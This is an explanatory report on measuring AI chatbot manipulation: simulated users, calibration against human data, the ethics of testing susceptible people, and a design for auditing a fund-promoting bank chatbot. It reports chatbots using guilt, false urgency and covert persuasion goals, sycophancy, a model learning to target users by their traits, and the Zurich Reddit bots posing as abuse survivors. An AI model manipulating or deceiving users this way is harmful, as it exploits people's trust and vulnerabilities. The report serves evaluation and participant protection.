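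GPT-5 changed participants' opinions on standard debate topics and on decisions in their own lives, and it also changed opinions in spoken conversations. In each case, opinions moved significantly further than in a control group that discussed something unrelated. That group had only nine people, so the experiment gives a poor estimate of how much opinions would have moved anyway.

A separate group of 84 people discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. A clustering algorithm sorted them by how their opinions changed during the conversation. The 44 people in one cluster moved an average of 4 points towards GPT-5's side. The 40 in the other moved an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither cluster well. A test that measured opinions only at the end would also miss the early peak, when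 someone might already have signed up for something or sent money.

The two clusters aren't evidence of two kinds of people, because the algorithm had to produce two and would have split a smooth range of responses the same way. Moore and colleagues say that the clusters mostly reflect how much people's opinions changed overall, and that they would need more data to distinguish subtler patterns. People who agreed more strongly with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the cluster whose opinions changed a lot, perhaps partly because their agreement had more room to drop. The researchers related the clusters to starting opinions and to GPT-5's style of argument, so their analysis doesn't show whether age, loneliness or personality would have predicted who changed their opinions.

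### A simulator with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated user that tracks its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of statements with probabilities and links between them. For the claim about social media, one supporting statement might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. A language model proposed four such beliefs for each of 27 debate topics, and a second model estimated how likely each combination of beliefs was. The researchers then removed beliefs that had no bearing on the main claim, which left an average of about 3.5 supporting beliefs per network.

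Each time the persuader sends a message, the simulator goes through these steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate points. For each point, it estimates the direction of support (p, from 0 to 1), the relevance to each belief (r, from 0 to 1), and how much the point relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program calculates the force of the point, f = (φ/3) × r, where φ is the strength of its rhetoric, weighted by the kinds of rhetoric this simulated person responds to. It also converts the direction into u = 2(p − 0.5), which runs from −1 to 1.
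3. If u is positive, the program multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + fu. If u is negative, it divides them by 1 + f|u|. It then recalculates the other probabilities in the network.
4. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

Suppose the simulated user gives the statement about attention span a 50% chance of being true, and the persuader makes a point in its favour with f = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Then u is 0.8, and the odds that the statement is true rise from 1 to 1.4, or a probability of 58%. If the user would accept the main claim with 80% probability when the statement is true and 30% when it is false, belief in the main claim rises from 55% to 59%.

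The program calculates each change, so a simulated user can't swing from one extreme to the other just because the language model has written an enthusiastic reply. But the simulated people are crude in other ways. Each responds to only one of logic, emotion and authority, and Moore and colleagues left out trust and threats to identity. The simulator would need new parts to represent someone who believes a companion chatbot because it feels like a friend.

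Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two ordinary language models. One had only a prompt, and the other also had a description of the belief network but did not use the program to update it. GPT-5.4 read conversations and belief ratings from people and from all three simulators, and scored how human the person being persuaded seemed:

| | Human-likeness score (0–100) | Average error in replaying real participants (points) | Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim (points) | Average gap between arguing for and against (points) |
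|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 15.1 | – | – |
| Belief network | 81.3 | 14.3 | −6.9 | 7.7 |
| Prompt only | 64.7 | 14.5 | +7.6 | 15.4 |
| Prompt describing the network | 64.2 | 14.5 | +9.8 | 23.6 |

The belief network scored about as high as real people, and the prompted models scored about 15 points lower. But these scores only measure how human a conversation looks to GPT-5.4, not whether a real person would have changed their mind at that point. The belief-network simulator used GPT-5.4-mini, from the same family as the judge, so the two may reflect the same assumptions about how people talk.

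The replay test in the second column is a better check of accuracy. The researchers gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real participants and compared the results with the final beliefs of people who had started out similarly. The figure for people is the error from using other participants with similar starting beliefs as the prediction. The simulators were within 0.3 points of one another on this test, although their human-likeness scores differed by almost 17 points. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result because it covers one topic. It gives little reason to think that the belief network predicts real people's opinions better than an ordinary prompt.

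### The persuader that only repeats itself

The third column of the table shows the most obvious failure of the prompted models. Moore and colleagues wrote a simple persuader that stated in every message only that the claim was true, or only that it was false. Both prompted models moved further in response to this persuader than to GPT-5. In one conversation about internet censorship, the model with only a prompt moved 0.3 points in response to GPT-5's arguments and 89 points in response to the bare assertion. The belief network moved less in response to the repetition than to real arguments.

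The prompted models also responded very differently to arguments for and against the same claim. On whether people convicted of serious crimes should regain the right to vote, one simulated user moved 92 points when the persuader argued in favour. A matching user who started at the opposite extreme didn't move at all when the persuader argued against. This difference comes from a bias in the model that plays both users, but a tester might mistake it for a difference between liberal and conservative personas.

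These faults affected which persuader looked most dangerous. Five current language models and the repeating persuader each argued with every simulator. The repeating persuader ranked first of the six with one prompted simulator and second with the other, but last with the belief network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the belief network than with the prompted simulators. A company comparing its new model with competitors' models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which was more persuasive by changing the simulated user.

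The belief network's ranking seems more plausible, but Moore and colleagues didn't test the six persuaders on people, so nobody knows how close it is to the human ranking. Repetition does sometimes make people more likely to believe a claim, so a simulator that ignored repetition completely would also be wrong.

### How simulated users change the chatbot's behaviour

Simulated users can distort a test before anyone measures a change of opinion, because chatbots respond to how users write. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The AI agent serving them all, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

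The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving all the relevant details at once, staying polite and rarely complaining when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and satisfaction into a similarity score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models specially trained to imitate people or simulate users scored between 47 and 67.

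Zhou and colleagues used what they had learned about the differences to prompt GPT-5-mini to behave more like a real person. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one small experiment, and a better prompt might work, but the result suggests that testers should check a persona against real conversations after every revision, since fixing one fault can introduce another.

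An overly cooperative simulated user could distort a manipulation test in either direction. It may give in to weak arguments, which makes the chatbot look more effective than it is. It may also resist so little that the chatbot never needs to use guilt or false urgency.

In Kirk and colleagues' conversations, the distortion built up over several turns. A language model rated the simulated twins' sycophancy towards the chatbots at 3.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.2 for people. The twins also disclosed more about themselves. In real conversations, flattery from either side tended to produce more flattery from the other, but chatbots talking to the twins became less sycophantic after the twins became more so.

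The twins were an even poorer model of how people bond with chatbots. When a chatbot tried to build a relationship, real users tended to do more of the same in their next message, but the simulated twins started out much friendlier than people and stayed that way whatever the chatbot did. A test of whether a companion chatbot gradually draws lonely people in would miss the effect if its simulated users behaved like this.

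A chatbot's propensity to manipulate also depends on whether the user is simulated. Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots were more sycophantic and more opinionated with simulated twins than with people. Manipulative cues were also more frequent in Akbulut and colleagues' synthetic dialogues than in conversations with participants. Simulated conversations can still show that a chatbot is capable of a tactic, but they are a poor way to estimate how often real users would encounter it.

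### Why resemblance isn't enough

Hullman and colleagues explain why a simulator validated on one experiment can be wrong about the next, even when it is accurate on average. Suppose half the population is lonely, and a chatbot moves everyone by 6 points, whether or not they are lonely. If a simulator predicts 8 points for lonely people and 4 for the rest, its average is correct, but it predicts a 4-point difference between the groups that doesn't exist.

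In general, the error in an estimated difference between two groups is

error in the difference = (average error for lonely people) − (average error for others)

This error can be large even when simulated and real averages match perfectly, and even when individual answers are highly accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but a regression using its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Choi and colleagues' simulated respondents followed their profiles too closely, which shows that errors related to people's traits occur in practice.

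An experiment may also have been described in a model's training data. The model could then reproduce the results from memory but fail on a new experiment. A review of 53 studies comparing people with language models found that only one had tested the models on new scenarios. To use simulated answers in place of human ones, a researcher would need to know that the material wasn't in the training data and that the model's errors were unrelated to the traits under study. Knowing the second for certain would require the human data that the simulation was meant to replace.

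### Calibrating simulations on people

Statistical calibration uses simulated answers without assuming that they are right. Researchers collect answers from a modest number of people, have a model predict the answers of those same people, and then have it predict answers for a much larger sample from the same population. One method that Hullman and colleagues describe, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

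estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for the larger sample)

Suppose 200 people move 5.0 points on average. The model predicts 9.0 points for these people and 8.4 for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 5.0 − (9.0 − 8.4) = 4.4 points. The model overpredicts by about 4 points, but this error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. The remaining 0.6-point adjustment reflects the model's prediction that these 200 people are slightly easier to persuade than the population as a whole. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are uninformative, λ will be close to zero and the estimate close to the plain human average.

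So far the gains have been small. In one study, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. Two large surveys showed gains of up to 14%. The size of the gain depends on the correlation ρ between the model's predictions and people's answers. With n human answers and N simulated ones, and the best choice of λ,

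effective number of people = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

In the study of moral dilemmas, a 13% gain in the effective number of people implies a correlation of about 0.35. Doubling the effective number would require a correlation of about 0.74. If a manipulation test achieved the same 13% gain, the trial that needed 15,300 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.8 points would still need about 13,600.

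Calibration also requires answers from real people in the group the tester wants to understand. To estimate whether loneliness changes a chatbot's effect, testers need both lonely people and people who aren't lonely in each of the chatbot and control groups, so they can correct the model's errors separately for all four combinations. Testers can't use answers from healthy volunteers to learn how a model errs when simulating someone with delusions, and the persona audits had no matching data from real users in crisis.

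Researchers can also use simulations only to decide what to test on people. In one set of simulated social interactions, such as bargaining over a mug, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. It got two of the smaller effects wrong, which is a drawback for anyone looking for modest differences in susceptibility. A tester who dropped every trait that made no difference in simulation could easily drop the one that matters in people, and Choi and colleagues' results suggest that this would be likely to happen with social isolation.

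## The ethics of studying susceptible people

Researchers can't correct a simulation's errors about lonely or confused people without responses from real ones, and getting those responses means exposing susceptible people to manipulation. But if researchers leave these people out, companies release chatbots without knowing how the chatbots affect them, and the effects first appear in users who never agreed to be in a test.

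### The Belmont principles

Ethics boards in the United States work from the Belmont Report, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) published after a national commission reviewed abuses in medical research. In the best-known case, at Tuskegee in Alabama, government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and giving extra protection to those who are less able to do so. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing the benefits of research and minimizing its risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

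The principle of justice seems to allow recruiting people for their susceptibility when that susceptibility is what the study is about. The Belmont Report warns against choosing people for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability", but it accepts reasons directly related to the problem under study. The doctors in the Tuskegee study had no scientific reason to study only poor Black men in rural Alabama, because syphilis was never confined to them. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot exploits lonely people has a reason to recruit lonely people.

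Justice is also a reason to include susceptible people. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how researchers exclude people with mental illness by rigidly labeling them as vulnerable, which leaves them less protected because researchers learn so little about them. Since 2024, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, has instructed researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them.

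A trial also exposes far fewer highly susceptible people than an untested release. If 2% of users are highly susceptible, releasing a chatbot to 100 million users exposes two million highly susceptible people. A trial with 1,000 people per arm exposes 100, even if they make up 10% of each arm. But if the developer would release the chatbot whatever the result, the trial would put those 100 people at risk without preventing any harm. An ethics board could therefore ask the developer to state in advance which results would delay or change the release.

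Respect for persons requires each participant's free agreement, however large the benefit to future users, and the trait under study may weaken that agreement. People who are easily persuaded by strangers may also be easily persuaded to join a study. *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* lists six types of vulnerability that the philosopher Kenneth Kipnis identified as threats to consent. They include cognitive vulnerability and deferential vulnerability, in which a person goes along with what others want despite private reluctance. A written invitation and a few days to discuss it with someone would protect consent better than a friendly recruiter would.

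Using a general sample doesn't keep susceptible people out of a study either. If loneliness was as common among Akbulut and colleagues' participants as it is worldwide, about 1,700 of the 10,101 were lonely, and about 1,100 of those talked with a chatbot that had a covert goal. Nobody can check whether they fared worse than the others, because the questionnaires did not cover loneliness. *Vulnerability in research ethics* also warns that online recruitment algorithms may produce samples that are more vulnerable than average.

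### Consent to being deceived

A participant who knows that a chatbot is trying to push her towards a risky fund will read its messages differently, so testers usually hide its goal. The Belmont commission accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions: the research truly requires it, any undisclosed risks to participants are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan to explain the deception afterwards, known as debriefing.

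Studies of AI influence differ in how much they hide from participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), they knew they were talking to an AI that mimicked human behaviour, but not which conversational strategies it used. The researchers revealed these strategies in stages during an interview, and participants could then withdraw their data.

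Testers may be hiding more from participants than they need to. Jones and colleagues told students on the consent form that the study required some deception, and a consistently wrong model still persuaded those who got no feedback 48% of the time. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias beforehand did not reduce the effect. Fan and colleagues' 15-minute tutorial did make people more resistant, so a thorough warning might change the result when a sentence on a form does not. A tester could measure the effect of a general warning by giving it to a random half of participants. If it made no difference, leaving it out of later studies would be hard to justify.

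Participants can agree to be misled without being told what about, which ethicists call authorised deception. This is only partial consent, because they cannot weigh risks they haven't heard of. The consent form can keep the chatbot's goal secret and still say that the conversation may upset them or change their minds about something that matters to them.

### Google DeepMind's arrangements

Akbulut and colleagues show that careful design can reduce the risks. Participants in their policy experiments believed that local civic groups were partners in the study, while those in the finance and health experiments thought they were testing new AI platforms. Because the groups, funds and supplements were all invented, no one could lose savings or take a harmful pill, and only a bonus of a few dollars was at stake. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory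 comprehension quiz, which guards against participants skipping the debriefing to collect their payment.

The policies, however, were real. A British participant whom the chatbot had turned against facial recognition could leave the study still opposed to it. The quiz tested whether she understood the explanation, but someone can understand that a chatbot had a hidden goal and still hold the view it gave her.

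Participants also had to stay in their browser window so that they could not discover that the charities didn't exist. The same rule stopped them from looking up what the chatbot told them. People who normally check a claim or ask a relative before deciding lost that protection during the study.

An internal Google DeepMind ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. That is better than leaving the decision to the product team, but the company whose AI is being tested still runs the board. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had approval from an Oxford University ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and neither institution sells chatbots.

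### Whether debriefing undoes a changed belief

Standard debriefing often fails on political topics. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with neutral content. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have had no effect.

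Clayton and colleagues then tried a detailed fact-check, followed by a box that participants had to tick to confirm they had seen false information for research. In two experiments, this improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. But people who have just ticked a box calling a claim false may feel obliged to answer consistently, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement lasted.

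Other researchers have followed people for longer. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, questioned 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and then debriefing them in detail. False memories and beliefs had declined, and small effects on planned health behaviour had disappeared, but only 41% of the original participants completed the follow-up. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of induced false memories, 101 of 123 people responded three days after the debriefing, and very few of them still held the false memory or belief. The researchers acknowledge that people who resented the deception may have been less likely to reply.

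The closest evidence for chatbots comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a language model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants about the deception, and the model rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant who began 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour was 99% sure after the first conversation and 10% sure after the second.

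Rebutting specific claims seems to matter more than admitting to bias. In the study of writing assistants, telling people afterwards that the assistant had been biased did not reduce its influence.

Opinions are harder to restore than factual beliefs. If a chatbot has persuaded a participant to support a policy, there may be no false claim to rebut, and arguing the other side could push her past her original position. Moving her 6 points below her starting belief in a conspiracy theory benefits her, but moving her view of the minimum wage 6 points past where it started would just be more influence. Testers could instead show the participant her original rating, present both sides and ask her to decide again.

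Leaving participants to recover from a study's influence on their own is risky. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot discuss minor wrongs with 53 young adults in Hong Kong for five minutes each. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later the average was 6.8. High ratings tend to fall on a second measurement, but the researchers report checks that ruled this out as the explanation. They do not mention a debriefing in their account of the procedure.

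These studies don't show how well debriefing works on the most susceptible people. People who are easily persuaded by a claim may also be easily persuaded by its correction. But Greene and Murphy describe a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a claim after forgetting that it was corrected, and this could be worse for someone with a failing memory. Debriefing can also hurt a lonely participant, who learns that his patient listener was following a script and that he fell for it.

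### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview forum. For some comments, other language models first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. In 43% of the 1,532 surviving comments, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience. The invented characters included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, according to 9to5Mac's *Reddit users ‘psychologically manipulated’ by unauthorized AI experiment*. The researchers also falsely told the model in a prompt that the users had given informed consent.

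The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan a year earlier and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that they did not follow this advice. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

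The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the researchers said the benefits outweighed the risks and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. The forum's members did invite strangers to change their minds, and a covert experiment keeps people from behaving artificially because they know they are being studied. But members had agreed to argue under rules that banned undisclosed AI. Because the study was secret, the team could not ask anyone's age or screen out people in distress, so a survivor of sexual assault might have confided in a bot posing as one. The results were not published, so the public gained little from the burden placed on the people involved.

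Research without consent continued on Reddit after the episode, though not all of it is equally serious. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used automated accounts, some posing as human, to give users awards. The researchers thought it pointless to explain the study in private messages because users would not remember the award, so they planned to explain it in a public post instead. A public post may be enough for an unexpected award, but it wouldn't be enough for someone who had changed her mind about a serious matter.

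### Children and adults with reduced capacity

For research that federal agencies conduct or fund, US rules normally require a parent's permission to study a child, and the child's agreement if the child is old enough to give it. If a study involves more than minimal risk and doesn't directly benefit the child, a local board can approve it only if the extra risk is minor and the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the child has. Being easily influenced as a teenager is unlikely to count as such a condition, so a manipulation test on ordinary teenagers would in practice have to be minimal-risk.

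Minimal risk means risk no greater than people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. About three-quarters of American teenagers have used AI companions, but this doesn't show that a test conversation with one poses minimal risk. Nobody has measured the danger of everyday companions, so it shouldn't be treated as an acceptable baseline, and those companions aren't following a researcher's instructions to manipulate. If a study requires deceiving the teenager, researchers can still tell the parents everything.

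In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows research on adults who cannot consent only if it concerns the condition that impairs them and would not be as effective with people who can consent. Researchers must also consult someone who cares for the participant, and stop if the participant objects. A study of how chatbots treat people with dementia might qualify, but one that used them as convenient examples of susceptible users would not.

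Capacity to consent also depends on the decision. Many people with mild cognitive impairment can understand a simple study, and a tester can check this by asking them to explain it in their own words. Excluding everyone with the diagnosis would take the choice away from people who are able to make it.

### Vulnerability in layers

Legal categories are crude, and the philosopher Florencia Luna argues that researchers should think of vulnerability as layers instead. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains her view that layers can overlap and that people can gain or lose them. A 75-year-old widow may be vulnerable to a sales chatbot because she has nobody to discuss purchases with. She loses that layer while her daughter is staying with her, even though she is still 75 and widowed.

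Treating vulnerability as layers suits the evidence on AI influence better than listing vulnerable groups does. In Jones and colleagues' puzzles, how sure a student was of an answer mattered far more than her questionnaire scores, and people's vulnerability to financial exploitation seemed to vary with their relationships. Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, adds that researchers have obligations to avoid making a layer worse, to remove it if they can, and otherwise to reduce it. A tester who keeps a lonely participant from consulting anyone adds a layer, and could remove it by letting the participant phone someone before committing to anything.

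*Layered vulnerability and researchers’ responsibilities*, which draws on research with Kenyan adolescents living with HIV, found that sources of vulnerability may become clear only once a study is under way. Approval at the start is therefore not enough.

*Familiar ethical issues amplified* raises the worry that vulnerability becomes less useful as a concept when it applies to everyone. Luna answers in Edinburgh Law School's *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021) that researchers have to think through each situation instead of relying on a fixed ranking. That is good advice for a conscientious researcher, but a company could think through its own study and conclude that no layer of vulnerability applied. An outsider can easily check a fixed category, such as whether participants were over 18, so fixed categories make sense as a legal minimum, with layers guiding decisions within those limits.

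### Targeting, stereotypes and private data

A list of the traits that make people give in could help fraudsters choose their targets. Sabour and colleagues faced a similar problem with their manipulative prompts. They published them, arguing that other researchers needed to reproduce the work and that a hidden goal alone worked about as well as elaborate tactics. Their argument doesn't address whether to publish information about who is susceptible.

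Single traits have so far predicted too little to help a fraudster much, but combinations may be more useful. Costello and colleagues used an algorithm to sort participants by many characteristics, then compared the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory with that of arguing against it. The effects differed by 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI were swayed more and frequent users less, and a company could guess at both traits from its own records. Researchers could publish average effects by trait and let only vetted colleagues use the trained algorithm. This would do little to restrain large developers, who can run their own experiments on millions of users, but it would give regulators a standard to hold them to.

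Findings about groups can also turn into stereotypes. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* notes that the label "vulnerable" is hard to remove once a group has it. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and susceptibility, so their data would not support a headline calling pensioners gullible. Even a real difference between groups can be a poor guide to individuals. If lonely people were on average 0.2 standard deviations more susceptible than others, a randomly chosen lonely person would be more susceptible than a randomly chosen person who wasn't lonely only about 56% of the time. A bank that questioned every lonely customer's transfers on that basis would insult many people who needed no help.

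The data are dangerous because anyone who obtains a file of names and susceptibility scores can use it to pick targets. Sabour and colleagues kept identifying details in a separate encrypted database and used scripted scenarios so that participants did not have to reveal their own troubles. However, they also gave participants' personality traits to the chatbot, which ran on another company's model. Testers should withhold such scores from the chatbot unless they are testing personalisation. Removing names from transcripts may not be enough to hide who participants are, since a lonely person who talks for an hour may describe a town, an illness and a late husband's job.

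### Simulated users as a substitute

Exposing a person to manipulation is hard to justify if a simulated user can answer the research question. Simulated users are often enough to test propensity, meaning whether a chatbot will try to manipulate someone. For example, a tester can learn whether a chatbot will use guilt on someone who says she is lonely without exposing a lonely person to it. Testers can also use simulations to find and remove the most dangerous prompts before any person talks to the chatbot.

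Testing efficacy on simulated users instead of real people only moves the risk from study participants to the chatbot's eventual users. Simulated users poorly predict who gives in, so a reassuring simulation could lead a company to release a chatbot that harms the people the test was supposed to spare. Those people would not have consented to the risk, and nobody would debrief them afterward.

Simulation can raise questions of consent too. Aquilina and colleagues built their personas partly from news reports and court filings about real people's delusions, and a persona that keeps too many details could expose someone who has already suffered. They reduced that danger by recombining details from several cases. Personas that make every old woman lonely and confused would also build that stereotype into the test.

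### Safeguards

The easiest way to protect participants is to use harmless subject matter. Jones and colleagues used puzzles about physics and probability, so a student who left with a wrong answer about a helium balloon was unlikely to suffer for it. Costello and colleagues tested whether people would spread conspiracy theories by having them write mock social media posts instead of real ones. The drawback is that such tests are less realistic, since people may be more careful about their savings than about a physics puzzle.

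Screening is harder to get right. By excluding people with health conditions, Sabour and colleagues also removed many of the people a stress test is meant to study. A better screen would exclude people in immediate danger, such as those who are having suicidal thoughts, were recently bereaved or are currently being scammed, and keep those who are merely lonely or easily persuaded. Staff should offer help to the people they turn away.

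Drug trials often have an independent committee that can stop them early, and a manipulation trial with susceptible participants should have one too. The committee should look at individual outcomes, because the average effect can stay near zero while a few people are harmed. One serious incident should be enough to pause the trial. Even if none of the first 100 participants comes to lasting harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 3%.

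Participants should be able to stop at any time and keep their full payment. Otherwise, those who most need the money will feel least free to leave. Researchers should debrief participants straight after the final questions, correct each false claim and measure their beliefs again. They should check again a week or two later and telephone anyone who doesn't reply, since those people may have reacted worst to the study.

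## Designing a test with varied participants

Suppose a bank plans to release a financial advice chatbot that it has instructed to promote the bank's own fund. The bank wants to know whether the chatbot manipulates people into investing in the fund, and whether lonely, old or trusting customers give in more often than others. The bank and its figures are fictional, but most of the methods in the two-stage test below come from published studies.

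### Stage one: the same request from different users

In the first stage, simulated users all ask for the same advice, and testers change only what the users reveal about themselves. A user might say he has £20,000 in savings and ask whether to move it into the bank's fund. Depending on the version, he also says that he is 34 or 78, that he sees friends most days or has hardly spoken to anyone this month, and that he always checks advice elsewhere or trusts the chatbot more than anyone. Testers also vary whether he owns a cat or a dog, which should make no difference. They include this detail because Williams and colleagues' model learned to target users by their favourite colour.

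Four details with two versions each give 16 combinations. If the testers write 50 requests and run each one three times with every combination, they get 2,400 conversations, all of which count towards all four comparisons. For loneliness, they can compare 1,200 conversations with a lonely user and 1,200 with a sociable one. If the conversations are independent, the testers have more than an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share that contain a manipulative tactic.

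Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, ran a similar audit. They described 800 real American households to seven language models and asked how much of each household's money should be in stocks. Each household had two descriptions, which differed only in the answer to a question about financial risk that the same person had answered in 2007 and 2009. The recommended share in stocks moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the researchers sent an identical description twice, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' replies explained little of the difference. The bank also needs to repeat identical descriptions, because chatbots rarely give the same reply twice.

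A change in the recommendation isn't necessarily manipulation. A good adviser would tell a 78-year-old to take less risk, since he may need the money sooner. So the bank should count tactics, such as false urgency or discouraging the user from asking his family, separately from the advice. It should also delete the personal details before a judge model reads the transcript. Otherwise the judge might rate the same sentence worse because the user is lonely.

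The test should include follow-up messages, because models can behave differently in conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split a £97 prize between itself and a charity. It gave everything to the charity all 20 times. When it advised real people about the same decision, the donations it suggested averaged about £37.

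Scripting the follow-up messages keeps them identical across versions. The bank could then run a smaller set of conversations in which a language model improvises the user's side. If it compares several chatbots, it should keep the simulator's model, prompts and settings the same for all, as *ImpactBench* does. Each conversation should start with a fresh copy of the model, as in Belli and colleagues' test, so that one conversation can't affect the next.

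The bank can put more weight on differences between versions than on the overall rate of manipulation. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations with simulated users, 64.5% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to manipulate, and 22.3% did when it had only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice as high as with real people, but for both simulated users and real people, the rate with instructions was about three times the rate with only a covert goal.

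If the chatbot uses guilt more often on lonely users, the bank should fix this before anyone talks to it. If it uses the same tactics on all users, the second stage is still necessary, because those tactics may work better on some people than on others.

### Stage two: real people and a small bonus

In the second stage, adults choose between two invented funds for a £4 bonus. The promoted fund charges a higher fee and has no better returns, so choosing it costs a participant at most £1, which the researchers refund afterwards. Half the participants, chosen at random, talk with the version of the chatbot that the bank plans to release. The rest talk with a version that has no instruction to promote anything. Moore and colleagues' control group discussed an unrelated topic, but if the bank did the same, it would measure the effect of ordinary financial information together with that of the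 sales instruction.

The main outcome is whether a participant puts the bonus in the high-fee fund. Unlike the staked bonus in Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments, this choice shows whether someone followed the chatbot's advice. The bank should also copy those experiments' short quiz on how the payouts worked, since a confused participant might choose the worse fund without being persuaded.

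Participants' ratings of a chatbot would be a poor substitute for their decisions about money. Maier and colleagues asked participants how much of a £97 prize they would donate if they won it in a lottery, and promised to split the prize as the winner had chosen. Participants discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the AI's advice much more convincing than human advice (by 0.91 standard deviations), but average donations were £25.80 with the AI, £28.30 with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was significant. This doesn't rule out that chatbots can change such decisions, because the model wasn't instructed to persuade anyone and the results are also consistent with AI advice having reduced donations by as much as £10.

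Researchers need a pilot study to set the stakes. Salvi and colleagues let participants trade their chosen e-book for cash. In their pilot, almost everyone took a $2 offer, which would have left no room to see an effect, but about 35% kept the book when offered $1.

They also offered the swap again after telling participants which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point among those who had used a search engine. The bank could likewise let participants change funds after the debriefing. Someone persuaded by good reasons has little cause to switch, so the number who switch is a rough guide to how much of the effect was manipulation, though some people will switch out of annoyance and others will keep their fund out of pride.

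Asking for a provisional choice before the conversation would make the estimates more precise. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the initial donation accounted for about 69% of the remaining variation in final donations, so a study using it would need about a third as many people as one without it. The gain would be smaller for a yes-or-no choice. People may stick to a choice they have already stated, so both groups should answer the same question at the same point.

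### Measuring traits

Participants should fill in the questionnaires about a week before the conversation. The three-item UCLA scale measures loneliness with questions about how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Carrillo and colleagues used six questions to measure need for cognition and eight to measure trust in language models, and calculated age from date of birth. The bank could add a question about whether participants have someone to consult about money. Just before the conversation, it could ask how sure they are of their provisional choice.

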